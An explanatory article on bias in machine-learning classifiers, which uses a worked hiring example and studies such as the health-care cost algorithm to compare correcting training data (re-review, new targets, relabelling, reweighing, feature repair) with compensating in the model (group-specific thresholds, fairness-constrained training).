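# Removing bias from training data or compensating for it in the model: methods, ethics and responsibility

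## How bias gets into a model, and the two ways of correcting it

Bias correction in machine learning means changing a predictive model, or the data it learns from, so that its mistakes do not fall unfairly on one group of people. Employers, banks, hospitals and tax offices use such models to help choose whom to interview, lend to, treat or audit. The models learn from records of past cases, and any prejudice or gap in those records can pass into their predictions. Most research concerns protected groups, whose members share a characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin, on which the law forbids discrimination.

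An organisation with biased records can respond in two ways. Data-level bias removal makes the records describe people more accurately by collecting new data, correcting labels or removing bad entries. Compensatory correction leaves the errors in the records and offsets their effect, usually by adjusting the training objective, the finished model or the score a person needs to be accepted.

### How a classifier learns from records

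A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as suitable and unsuitable. For each past applicant, its training data contain features x (degrees, experience, test results) and a label y, the recorded outcome. Training searches for the function f whose outputs differ least from the labels. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes this as minimising the average, over the distribution of the training data, of a loss J(f(x), y), which measures the error on each record. A false label counts as much in that average as a true one. Testing the model on other records from the same source does not expose the problem, because their labels have the same fault.

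In a hypothetical hiring case, an employer receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and 500 applicants in each group are qualified. Past reviewers marked all 500 qualified A applicants suitable, but only 300 of the 500 qualified B applicants. They missed the other 200 at random, so nothing in a qualified B applicant's file made a miss more or less likely. They marked no unqualified applicant suitable. As a result, 50% of group A and 30% of group B are marked suitable, although 50% of each group is qualified.

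Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, analysed this kind of fault, in which every qualified member of the disadvantaged group runs the same risk (here 40%) of a false negative label. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) proved in *How to be fair?* that, for any given profile, the recorded probability of being qualified is then a linear function of the true one. In the hiring case, the B applicants' recorded chance of being qualified is 0.6 times their true chance. A profile that makes someone 80% likely to be qualified has a recorded rate of 80% in group A and 48% in group B. A classifier that accepts anyone whose recorded chance is above 50% will accept the A applicant and reject the B applicant with the same profile.

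To be accepted, a B applicant needs a true probability above 83% (0.5 divided by 0.6). If no profile in group B reaches that level, the classifier that best fits the records rejects the whole group. Blum and Stangl also derive this outcome in their model. The damage depends on how well the features identify qualified people. If they did so with certainty, the 300 true labels would outnumber the 200 false ones, and a classifier with a 0.5 cut-off would accept all 500. But an employer that ranks applicants by score and interviews the top hundred would still see only members of group A.

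Deleting the column for group membership rarely removes the bias, because a model can predict the group from other features. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls these features "redundant encodings".

### What can be wrong with the records

The hiring files suffer from label bias, meaning that their recorded outcomes are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from label noise, the generic disagreement between recorded and intended labels. They cite earlier work in which models coped well with noise but were sensitive to label bias even at modest scales. They study image segmentation, the task of marking which pixels of a picture belong to an object such as a face, a cell or a skin lesion.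 In dermatology, for instance, annotators may outline a lesion too loosely or too tightly depending on the patient's skin tone, so label bias is not limited to yes-or-no decisions about people.

Under-representation is a different fault, in which a group, or its successful members, appears in the data less often than in the population the model will judge. If the 200 misjudged B applicants had never entered the files, every remaining label would be true, but only 300 of 800 B applicants (37.5%) would appear suitable. Favier and colleagues show that such selective loss multiplies the odds by a constant, whereas label bias acts on the probability. For the 80% profile, the recorded figure falls to about 71%, a much milder distortion than the 48% under label bias.

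Real cases are rarely so clear-cut. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, attribute an Amazon recruitment tool's bias against women to the small number of women the company had previously hired. Favier and colleagues suspect over-representation in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The data behind its risk model relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may well have reported foreigners more readily than Dutch nationals for the same conduct. Suresh and Guttag note that even when a sample accurately reflects the population, a group making up 5% of that population will probably get less reliable predictions because the model has fewer examples to learn from.

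A developer can also pick the wrong target variable, the quantity that the model learns to predict. Favier and colleagues describe a US health-care algorithm that used patients' health costs as a stand-in for their health needs. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were on average sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Favier and colleagues class this as label bias, which falls under Suresh and Guttag's wider category of measurement bias. It deserves separate treatment because an audit of the cost records might find no mistake in them, and the remedy is to choose a different target variable.

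Suresh and Guttag use a story of two engineers to show why diagnosing the source of bias matters. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a hiring model, trained on human ratings, that favours men. He collects ratings of many more women, but the model doesn't improve because the new ratings come from the same raters.

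Finally, records can be accurate and still reflect past injustice. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias. Their example is an image search for "CEO" in 2018, when women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies it as a form of systemic bias, which can arise without conscious prejudice when a majority follows existing rules.

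Suppose a training college had long refused to admit group B, so that only 300 of the group's 1,000 applicants were qualified, and the reviewers marked exactly those 300 as qualified. The totals in the files would be the same as in the biased case. Hardt and colleagues proved more generally that a test using only group, outcome and prediction cannot distinguish between some situations that call for different ideas of fairness, so someone has to find out how the records came about.

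### Measuring fairness

Three measures appear often in the literature. In what follows, Ŷ = 1 means the model selects a person, and Y = 1 means the person is truly qualified.

- Demographic parity: the model selects the same share of each group, P(Ŷ=1 | A) = P(Ŷ=1 | B).
- Equal opportunity: it selects the same share of the qualified people in each group, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, B).
- Equalized odds: equal opportunity holds, and the model also wrongly selects the same share of the unqualified people in each group, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, A) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, B).

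Hardt and colleagues introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds because they found demographic parity inadequate. An employer could satisfy parity by choosing carefully in group A and carelessly in group B, as long as it selected the same percentage of applicants from each. Parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the outcome being predicted is more common in one group than in the other.

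Two of these measures depend on Y, and in practice the only available Y is the recorded label. A model that copied the past reviewers exactly would select 50% of group A and 30% of group B, and so fail demographic parity. It would pass equal opportunity if measured against the recorded labels, because it would select everyone labelled "suitable" in both groups. It would fail if measured against applicants' true qualifications, because it would select all the qualified applicants in group A but only 60% of those in group B. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives an example in which group B has the higher true rate. The classifier selects half of the positively labelled people in each group, but when checked against clean labels, it selects half of the positives in group A and two thirds of those in group B.

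The measures also conflict with one another when the groups differ in their share of qualified people. Let p be that share, t the fraction of a group's qualified people that the model selects, and f the fraction of its unqualified people that the model selects. The group's selection rate is then tp + f(1 − p). Equalized odds makes t and f the same for both groups, so the selection rates of groups A and B differ by (t − f)(p_A − p_B). Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero. When p_A and p_B are unequal, that is possible only if t = f, which means the model selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, as random selection would.

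At the imagined college that excluded group B, 500 applicants from group A and 300 from group B are qualified. A perfect selector takes exactly those people, which satisfies equalized odds but breaks parity. Adding 200 unqualified applicants from group B restores parity and keeps equal opportunity, but it wrongly selects 200 of the 700 unqualified people in group B (29%) and none in group A.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a related result that two research teams reached independently. A model is calibrated if a given score corresponds to the same chance of success in every group. When true rates differ between groups, a model cannot be calibrated and also satisfy equalized odds, except in special cases. These conflicts do not arise in the original hiring case because half of each group is qualified. Blum and Stangl also assume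 equal rates, and concede that this may not be realistic everywhere.

### Before, during and after training

Researchers usually sort correction methods by when they act. Pre-processing methods change the data before training. In-processing methods change the learning itself, for instance by adding a penalty for unequal treatment to the loss. Post-processing methods adjust the trained model's outputs without changing the model, for instance with a group-specific threshold, which is a different cut-off score for each group. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review that counted 123 publications on pre-processing, 212 on in-processing and 56 on post-processing.

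The distinction between removing bias and compensating for it may not match the one between pre-processing and later methods. However, *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) defines pre-processing as removing bias from training data, with reweighing as an example. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) similarly describes pre-processing as tackling bias "at its source".

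Reweighing does not fit that description. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) presents it alongside three other data methods. Reweighing gives training examples different weights so that group and outcome become statistically independent in the weighted data, but it changes no labels. In the hiring files, the 300 B applicants marked suitable would count for more, while the 200 misjudged B applicants would remain in the data as examples of people to reject, with somewhat less weight than before.

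The weights take effect only in training, through the loss, so *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) defines pre-processing to include changes in what each data point contributes to the loss. The classification of reweighing is unsettled. According to *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), an influential survey by Caton and Haas lists it under both pre-processing and in-processing.

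Weights can still be a good remedy. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) proved that training on suitably weighted biased labels is equivalent to training on the true labels, but with a somewhat different mix of cases. The proof assumes that the biased labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows. Jiang and Nachum consider it an advantage that their method leaves the labels unchanged, because a court might regard altered labels as falsified data. The method can give the employer a better model, but it will not identify the 200 people the reviewers misjudged.

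Changing labels does not guarantee more accurate records. Kamiran and Calders also describe "massaging", which relabels applicants chosen by a ranking model until the gap between the groups disappears. This corrects the records only if the model picks the applicants the reviewers misjudged. Favier and colleagues warn that changing the wrong labels can move the data even further from what would be fair.

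Whether reweighting works also depends on whether records are missing or mislabelled. If the 200 qualified B applicants were missing from the files, giving each of the remaining 300 a weight of 5/3 would bring the total back to 500 and restore the true proportions. If the files instead contain 200 false labels, reweighting cannot correct them.

Methods therefore differ in where they make the change and, separately, in whether they correct individual people's records or offset an error that stays in those records. The table shows both differences for the hiring case.

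| | Restores the truth about individuals | Offsets an error |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the data | New reviewers re-examine group B's files and correct the 200 false labels | Reweighing |
| Change in the model | A hidden variable stands for each person's true label (by estimate only) | Group-specific threshold |

Only re-examining the files removes bias from the data. Reweighing and the group-specific threshold both compensate for it, although reweighing is applied before training and the threshold after.

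The hidden-variable method is the hardest to classify. According to the original paper's abstract, reproduced in TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper*, it adds a variable for the unbiased label to a simple probabilistic classifier and fits the whole model to the recorded data. The fitted model gives each person a probability for that label. In the hiring case, a B applicant with the 80% profile whom the reviewers rejected is still about 62% likely to be qualified, but calculating this requires knowing or estimating the reviewers' 40% miss rate. The method counts as compensatory correction because it leaves the false labels in the files, even though it aims to recover the true ones. Wang and colleagues use a similar approach, a training loss that cancels group-dependent label errors on average, but it does not assign corrected labels to individuals.

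### Data supplier, developer and deployer

Different organisations often collect the data, train the model and make the hiring decisions. If a recruitment agency collected the 2,000 applications, had its staff review them and sold the resulting dataset, it is the data supplier. A software company that buys the dataset and trains a classifier on it is the developer; European Union law calls the party that puts such a system on the market the "provider". A supermarket chain that uses the classifier to choose whom to interview is the deployer.

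Their access to the data and the model limits how each can correct bias. The agency can send the files to new reviewers, but it may not know what its customers will build. The software company can reweight the data or change the training objective, but it may never have met an applicant or seen an original application. The supermarket chain may control only the cut-off score.

Waller and colleagues describe the stages of intervention similarly: pre-processing suits a party that has the training data but perhaps not the model, in-processing requires access to the model, and post-processing works on outputs alone. But to set group-specific thresholds by the method of Hardt and colleagues, the chain would also need to know each applicant's group and have an estimate of how scores relate to true qualification in each group. If that estimate comes from the agency's labels, it reintroduces the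 200 errors.

An employer can also be both developer and deployer, as when it trains a model on its own reviewers' marks and uses the model for its own hiring. Such an employer has no outside supplier to return the files to.

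## The case for correcting the data

An employer that trained a model on its own reviewers' marks still has the applications, so it can give the 700 it rejected from group B to new reviewers. If they judge every application correctly, they will find the 200 qualified applicants whom the first reviewers missed. Group B will then have 500 qualified applicants out of 1,000, the same as group A, and every label will be correct. A model trained on these labels needs no further adjustment, because applicants whose profile makes them 80% likely to be qualified are now labelled qualified 80% of the time in both groups.

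Correcting the labels removes the reviewers' mistakes that made the model unfair, so nobody has to allow for them later. The corrected files can be used to train any model, whereas a developer has to work out a group-specific threshold again for each new one. An outside auditor can also check the corrections by picking 20 of the 200 changed labels, reading the applications and judging whether the new labels are right. The auditor couldn't tell from the applications whether a fairness penalty in a training objective is the right size.

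In *Dataset Assessment Tools for the AI Act Compliance of High-Risk AI Systems*, Gallese and Falletti (2025) argue that researchers still focus on fairness in the model and give too little attention to fairness in the data. They recommend FAnFAIR, a tool that combines automatic statistical checks of a dataset with a human assessment of its context.

### Reviewing the files again

New reviewers will make mistakes too. If they also miss 40% of qualified B applicants at random, they will find 120 of the 200, and the group's suitable share will rise to 42% instead of 50%. If they share the first reviewers' habits, they may find fewer. They may also make a new kind of error by passing unqualified applicants. At an error rate of 5%, they would wrongly label 25 of the 500 unqualified B applicants as suitable. Hiding each applicant's group from the reviewers should help, to the extent that the rest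 of the file doesn't reveal it.

The employer can find out whether it has a problem before paying for all 700 reviews. Careful reviewers would find about 29 qualified applicants in a random sample of 100 rejected B files, and none in a sample of 100 rejected A files. In the case of the training college that had refused to admit group B, the files show the same totals, but reviewers would find no qualified applicants in either sample. The employer can therefore use a small review to tell the two cases apart, which it could not do from the group totals.

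The sample should include accepted files as well, because reviewing only one group's rejections can raise that group's acceptance rate but not lower it, even if the original decisions were correct.

### Collecting more data

More data helps when the model has seen too few examples or too few facts about each person. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) worked out how a developer can tell. They measure unfairness as the gap between two groups' error rates, and they split each group's error into three parts. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available features. Bias, in a narrower sense than elsewhere in this subject, is the extra error of a model that is too rigid to fit the group. Variance is the error that comes from having drawn one training sample and not another. The gap is then

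|(noise_A − noise_B) + (bias_A − bias_B) + (variance_A − variance_B)|.

Larger samples reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and new features reduce noise. Chen and colleagues proved that when noise differs between the groups, a developer can close the gap completely only by adding information or by making predictions worse than they need to be. They object to deliberately worsening predictions in medicine and criminal justice, where a wrong prediction can do serious harm. They argue that an organisation can often make a model fairer by spending money on data instead of reducing accuracy.

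To estimate how far additional data would reduce a model's error for each group, researchers can train the model on samples of increasing size n and fit a curve, αn^(−β) + δ, to each group's error. The first term shrinks as the sample grows. The constant δ is the error that would remain no matter how much similar data were added.

Chen and colleagues tried this on US census records, with a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. When the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, this gap shrank by 40%, and they estimated from fitted curves that it would be about 4 percentage points with unlimited data. They then looked for where the gap was widest. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, a much wider difference than in other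 occupations. They suggested that finer job categories for managers might reduce it. In a third dataset, of book reviews, their results suggested that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented sex could eliminate the gap.

Chen and colleagues leave biased labels out of their analysis, which matters in the hiring case. For the 80% profile, the best possible guess at the recorded label is wrong 20% of the time in group A and 48% of the time in group B. This difference would appear as noise, and the recommended remedy would be to collect more features. But the reviewers missed people at random, so no feature could explain the misses. Collecting more applications wouldn't help either if the same reviewers marked them.

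### Choosing a different target

Sometimes the target needs correcting, as with the US health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, which outside researchers can seldom do with a commercial product. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year. They use the scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra attention from nurses and doctors. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider it for patients above the 55th.

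The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Around the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care later cost $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients. They suggest several reasons, including poorer access to transport, less time for appointments because of jobs and child care, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' attitudes.

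"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" measured the bias's effect on a care programme by simulating a correction. The simulation replaced a healthier white patient above the algorithm's risk cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no model could know in advance, so the figure is a better measure of the disparity than of what a developer could achieve.

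A second experiment is closer to what a developer would do. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, each with a different target, and tested them on patients held back from training.

| Target | Black patients among the 3% with the highest scores |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

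Changing the model's target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients. The top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, down from 16.5%. Doctors' judgement did little to close the gap in Black patients' share. Black patients were 19.2% of those enrolled, but would have been 29.2% if the programme had taken the same number of patients with the worst predicted health.

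The developer, not the data supplier, chose cost as the target. Obermeyer and colleagues consider the choice understandable, because the programme was partly meant to save money and the whole industry predicted costs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* adds that the choice would have passed a conventional test of validity, since cost reliably measures how much care people use.

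Developers can compare targets before building anything large. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method called AEquity and applies it to the same three targets. The method identified the least biased target using a race-balanced sample of 1,024 records, 3% of the available data.

### Relabelling and reweighing

Where nobody can reopen the files, a developer can still edit the dataset by statistical means. Massaging, the relabelling method of Kamiran and Calders, begins with a model trained on the existing labels, which ranks everyone by how likely they are to be marked suitable. The developer takes the highest-ranked rejected people in the disadvantaged group and marks them suitable, then takes the same number of the lowest-ranked accepted people in the other group and marks them unsuitable. The number of changes in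 each group is

M = (gap in suitable rates) × n_A × n_B / (n_A + n_B).

For the hiring files, M is 0.2 × 1,000 × 1,000 / 2,000, or 100, and both groups end up 40% suitable. But every accepted A applicant was qualified, so all 100 demotions are new errors. If the ranking is perfect, all 100 promotions go to misjudged B applicants, but another 100 remain misjudged, so the files still contain 200 false labels. If the ranking is no better than chance, only about 29 promotions are correct and the number of false labels rises to about 343.

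A different way of choosing whom to relabel may do better. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) describes a method by Luong and colleagues that changes labels so that similar people receive similar ones. If the employer compared each rejected B applicant with similar A applicants, it would promote the B applicants with the 80% profile and be right about 62% of them, without having to demote anyone in group A.

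For reweighing, Kamiran and Calders give each record the weight

P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label),

which is how often the combination would occur if group and label were independent, divided by how often it does occur. Overall, 40% of the hiring files carry the label "suitable", so the weights are as follows.

| | Applicants | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, suitable | 500 | 0.80 | 400 |
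| A, unsuitable | 500 | 1.20 | 600 |
| B, suitable | 300 | 1.33 | 400 |
| B, unsuitable | 700 | 0.86 | 600 |

Both groups are again 40% suitable, which makes them equal but wrong, because half of each group is qualified.

Reweighing still improves the model. A classifier that can tell the groups apart now accepts A applicants with a true chance of at least 60% and B applicants with a true chance of at least 65%, instead of 50% and 83%. This removes most of the unfairness between the groups, but some qualified A applicants lose places that accurate records would have given them.

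Massaging and reweighing both miss the true rate because Kamiran and Calders chose to keep the overall share of positive labels fixed. They had in mind organisations with limited places, such as a bank that can make only so many loans. They also declined to guess which people had the wrong label, since any guess would favour the methods built on it. Equality in the training data does not guarantee equality in the results. According to *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (2015), massaging reduced discrimination imprecisely at many acceptance rates and sometimes overshot, putting the other group at a disadvantage.

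### Weights that estimate the true labels

Jiang and Nachum treat the recorded labels as altered versions of unknown true labels, and look for weights that undo the change. They therefore don't assume that the overall share of positive labels is correct. The developer starts with equal weights, trains a classifier and measures how far it falls short of a chosen fairness standard. If it selects too few people from group B, the developer raises the weight of B's positive records, lowers the weight of its negative ones, and trains again. The developer repeats this until the classifier meets the standard.

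Researchers tested reweighting on pictures of handwritten digits, after changing the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". A classifier trained on the altered labels identified 88.2% of the test images correctly. Weighting the training images raised that to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% achieved with the true labels. The researchers had to tell the method that 10% of images should be twos. An employer using it would need similar knowledge about its applicants, for example what share of them are actually qualified.

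The main weakness of the approach is that its proof assumes the true labels already satisfy the chosen fairness measure. Under demographic parity, this holds for the original hiring case, where half of each group is qualified. It does not hold for the college that excluded group B, where the true rates differed, so the method would push the model away from true labels.

The hiring case also departs from the theory in how bias changes the labels. Under the assumptions of Jiang and Nachum, and with demographic parity as the measure, bias multiplies a group's odds of a positive label by a constant. The reviewers' random misses instead multiplied the probability by 0.6, so no single pair of weights can recover the true probability for every profile. If B's positive and negative records are weighted 7 to 3, the classifier correctly accepts B applicants whose true chance is above 50%, but it gives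 the profile with a true chance of 80% a score of only 68%. The employer's yes-or-no decisions would still be right, but the wrong scores would matter if it ranked applicants and interviewed the top hundred.

### Changing the features

A common objection to data correction is that bias remains in the features. Kamiran and Calders compared decision trees trained with and without the protected attribute on four datasets. In a Dutch census, deleting the attribute cut the gap between groups from 35 to 18 percentage points. The gap hardly changed in the other three datasets, and in US census income data it went from 16.5 to 16.7. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, give the example of a parole model. A developer can drop ethnic origin, but the number of previous offences may reflect racial bias in policing, and so may much else in the file. The developer must then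 either discard nearly all the data or keep data known to be biased.

The objection that a model can infer an applicant's group from other features applies more to deleting columns than to correcting labels. Once new reviewers have found the 200 misjudged applicants and corrected their labels, A and B applicants with the same profile are equally likely to be labelled qualified. Inferring an applicant's group then doesn't improve the model's predictions.

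When the features themselves are the problem, a developer can alter them. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed a method now known as the disparate impact remover. It leaves the labels alone and works on one numerical feature at a time:

1. Find each person's rank within their own group.
2. Look up the value that each group has at that rank.
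3. Replace the person's value with the median of those values.

One example uses invented test scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. Everyone keeps their place within their group, and nobody can tell from the new score whether a person is a man or a woman. For a milder change, a developer can move each value only part of the way. The method adjusts each feature separately, so combinations of features may still differ between groups.

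Feldman and colleagues see it as an advantage that a developer can train any classifier on the repaired data. However, *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) notes that the implementation it tested also alters the test data. A company that used the method this way would have to know each new applicant's group and change the application before scoring it. Although the repair is made in the data, it compensates for bias rather than making the records more accurate, since nobody in the example scored 625.

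In the hiring case, a repair that hid group membership completely would leave all 200 false labels in place but spread their effect over all applicants. The classifier could no longer treat the groups differently, so it would apply the same threshold, a true chance of 62.5%, to every applicant. The table compares this repair with the other methods.

| Method | False labels left | True chance needed, group A | True chance needed, group B |
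|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 200 | 50% | 83% |
| Perfect re-review | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Reweighing | 200 | 60% | 65% |
| Complete feature repair | 200 | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Editing features can also destroy information that the model needs. Feldman and colleagues scored their models by averaging the accuracy on positive and negative cases, so guessing earns 50%. Fully repairing the features lowered the score from about 74% to 72% on US income data, where the protected attribute was sex, and from about 72% to 50% on German credit data, where it was age. They point out that a loss of accuracy may be welcome if the accuracy came from reproducing past discrimination. That could explain a small fall, but it is hard to believe that everything the German model had learned about credit risk was prejudice against the young.

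### When the truth is out of reach

Re-review works in the hiring case because the evidence is still in the files, but often the evidence needed to correct the data never existed. A bank cannot look up whether the people it refused would have repaid. An employer that rereads an old application gets only a second opinion about the applicant. To learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job, it would have to hire some of the people it would normally reject. In health care, as Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge, no single measure captures how sick someone is, so even the better target was an approximation.

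Kusner and Loftus explain that statistics alone cannot determine which account of cause and effect is right, because different accounts can fit the same dataset equally well. Choosing between them also takes experiments and expert knowledge. One experiment they describe is to show health-care professionals two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group, and compare the recommended treatments.

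An employer could test its reviewers in the same way, with pairs of invented applications. If they accept the A version of a strong application every time and the B version 60% of the time, their miss rate for strong B applications is 40%. The employer can use that rate to correct its model, but it cannot correct its files because it still does not know which 200 people the reviewers misjudged.

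## The case for compensating in the model

Once an employer knows its reviewers' 40% miss rate, it can correct its decisions by changing one threshold. Because a B applicant's recorded chance is 0.6 times the true one, a true chance of 50% appears in the files as 30%. If the employer accepts A applicants above 50% and B applicants above 30%, it makes the same decisions as it would with true labels and a 50% threshold for both groups. The B applicant with the 80% profile, whose recorded chance is 48%, now gets an interview. An employer that ranks applicants can instead divide the B scores by 0.6, which turns 48% back into 80%.

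One reason to compensate for bias in the model is that its output determines whether applicants get an interview or a rejection, whatever the state of the training data. Records of human decisions are also never completely free of bias. Some unfairness arises only when a particular dataset is combined with a particular training method, and only the developer can see this happen.

### Why clean data may not be enough

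Representative data is hard to collect. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* gives the example of an app that gathered data on a city's potholes. People in poorer neighbourhoods were less likely to have a smartphone to run it, so the data understated the number of potholes there. The article treats the need for large, diverse datasets as a truism among fairness researchers, but describes collecting them in practice as an unsolved problem.

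The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2021 that better data could not remove all bias. According to FinRegLab's summary of *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, her reasons are that real-world data are messy and that developers cannot accurately foresee which features will cause bias. Design choices can also add bias. Hooker's examples are the length of training and the use of differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that nobody can work out from a model whether its training data included a particular person. Both can affect accuracy for groups under-represented in the data, because a model usually learns common patterns before rare ones and noise tends to obscure patterns that occur in only a few records. A hiring model could therefore be less accurate for a small group even if every label in its training data were correct.

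*Bias in the Machine?* restates part of Hooker's argument as two conditions for a successful "data fix". The developer must know in advance which sensitive attributes lead to harm, and the dataset must label those attributes completely and reliably. These conditions rarely hold. But a developer who compensates in the model also has to decide which groups to compare and find out who belongs to them, so this objection applies to both approaches. The point about design choices supports compensation more strongly, because correct labels would not solve that problem.

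### Group-specific thresholds

The simplest compensation leaves the trained model alone. Hardt and colleagues take its score R and accept a person from group g if R > t_g, where t_g is that group's threshold. For equal opportunity, the developer looks for thresholds that satisfy

P(R > t_A | Y=1, A) = P(R > t_B | Y=1, B)

and picks the pair with the lowest expected loss. Equalized odds usually requires an element of chance. The developer sets two thresholds for each group, accepts everyone above the upper one, rejects everyone below the lower one and draws lots for those in between.

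Hardt and colleagues tested the method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 for a hypothetical lender that makes money only on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. They compared the lender's profit under the method with what it could earn if it chose a threshold for each racial group without any fairness rule.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
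| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

A single threshold for everyone made it much harder for Black people who would not have defaulted to qualify than for white people who would not have defaulted. Equal opportunity removes that difference at the lender's expense. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the "burden of uncertainty" moves from the applicants to the company, which can reduce the cost by investing in better predictions. They also advise developers to try better features and more data first, and to adjust thresholds only when that is no longer an option.

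The right threshold depends on what went wrong with the records. If the 200 qualified B applicants had been missing from the files instead of mislabelled, the correct threshold for group B would be 0.375, and a threshold of 0.30 would accept B applicants with a true chance as low as 42%. At the college that refused group B, the labels are accurate, so a threshold of 0.30 would accept B applicants with a true chance of 30%. Blum and Stangl infer the share of qualified B applicants that reviewers recognised by comparing the groups' recorded rates (30% divided by 50% gives 0.6, so reviewers missed 40%). This works only if the groups are equally qualified. An employer that tests its reviewers with paired applications doesn't need that assumption.

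### Training under a fairness constraint

A developer can instead build fairness into the training objective. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, wrote the task as

minimise err(Q) subject to Mμ(Q) ≤ c.

Here Q is a mixture of classifiers, and the system draws one at random for each decision. The mixture's error rate is err(Q). The vector μ(Q) lists the rates that matter for fairness, such as the share of each group selected, and M and c define the inequalities these rates must satisfy. For demographic parity, each group's selection rate may differ from the overall rate by at most a chosen amount. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), which documents the version in the AIF360 toolkit, notes that two groups' rates can therefore differ by up to twice that amount, since one may be above the overall rate and the other below it.

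To solve the problem, Agarwal and colleagues put a price λ on breaking each constraint:

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + λᵀ(Mμ(Q) − c).

The algorithm then alternates between two tasks:

1. Train a classifier that minimises L at the current prices.
2. Measure how far it breaks each constraint, and raise the price where it breaks one.

The algorithm stops when neither a different classifier nor different penalties would change L by more than a small tolerance, and it returns the average of all the classifiers it has trained. The name "reduction" comes from the first step, which reduces fair training to ordinary training with a different weight for each mistake. This works with any learning method that accepts weighted examples.

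With two groups and demographic parity, the penalties add δ_g to the loss for accepting someone from group g, and they balance so that p_A δ_A + p_B δ_B = 0, where p is each group's share of the data. The groups in the hiring files are the same size, so accepting an A applicant adds δ to the loss and accepting a B applicant subtracts δ. The constraint thus leads a classifier that can tell the groups apart to use group-specific thresholds that nobody set, accepting A applicants with a recorded chance above (1 + δ)/2 and B applicants with one above (1 − δ)/2.

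If both groups have the same mix of profiles, parity holds at δ = 0.25. The thresholds are 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B, and both correspond to a true chance of 62.5%. The groups get equal treatment, but the employer is too strict with both, because err(Q) still treats the 200 false labels as correct. Thresholds of 0.50 and 0.30 would be better, but the employer needs to know the miss rate to set them, whereas it can apply the constraint without knowing that rate.

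Agarwal and colleagues compared their reductions method with reweighing, relabelling and group-specific thresholds on four datasets about income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. Almost all the methods greatly reduced unfairness with little loss of accuracy, except on the occupation data, from the Dutch census, where error rose the most. Reweighing often left substantial gaps between groups. Group-specific thresholds closed the gaps, but sometimes with more errors than the reductions method made at the same level of fairness. Errors were counted against the recorded labels, so the comparison cannot show which method would do best against true ones.

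### Adversarial training

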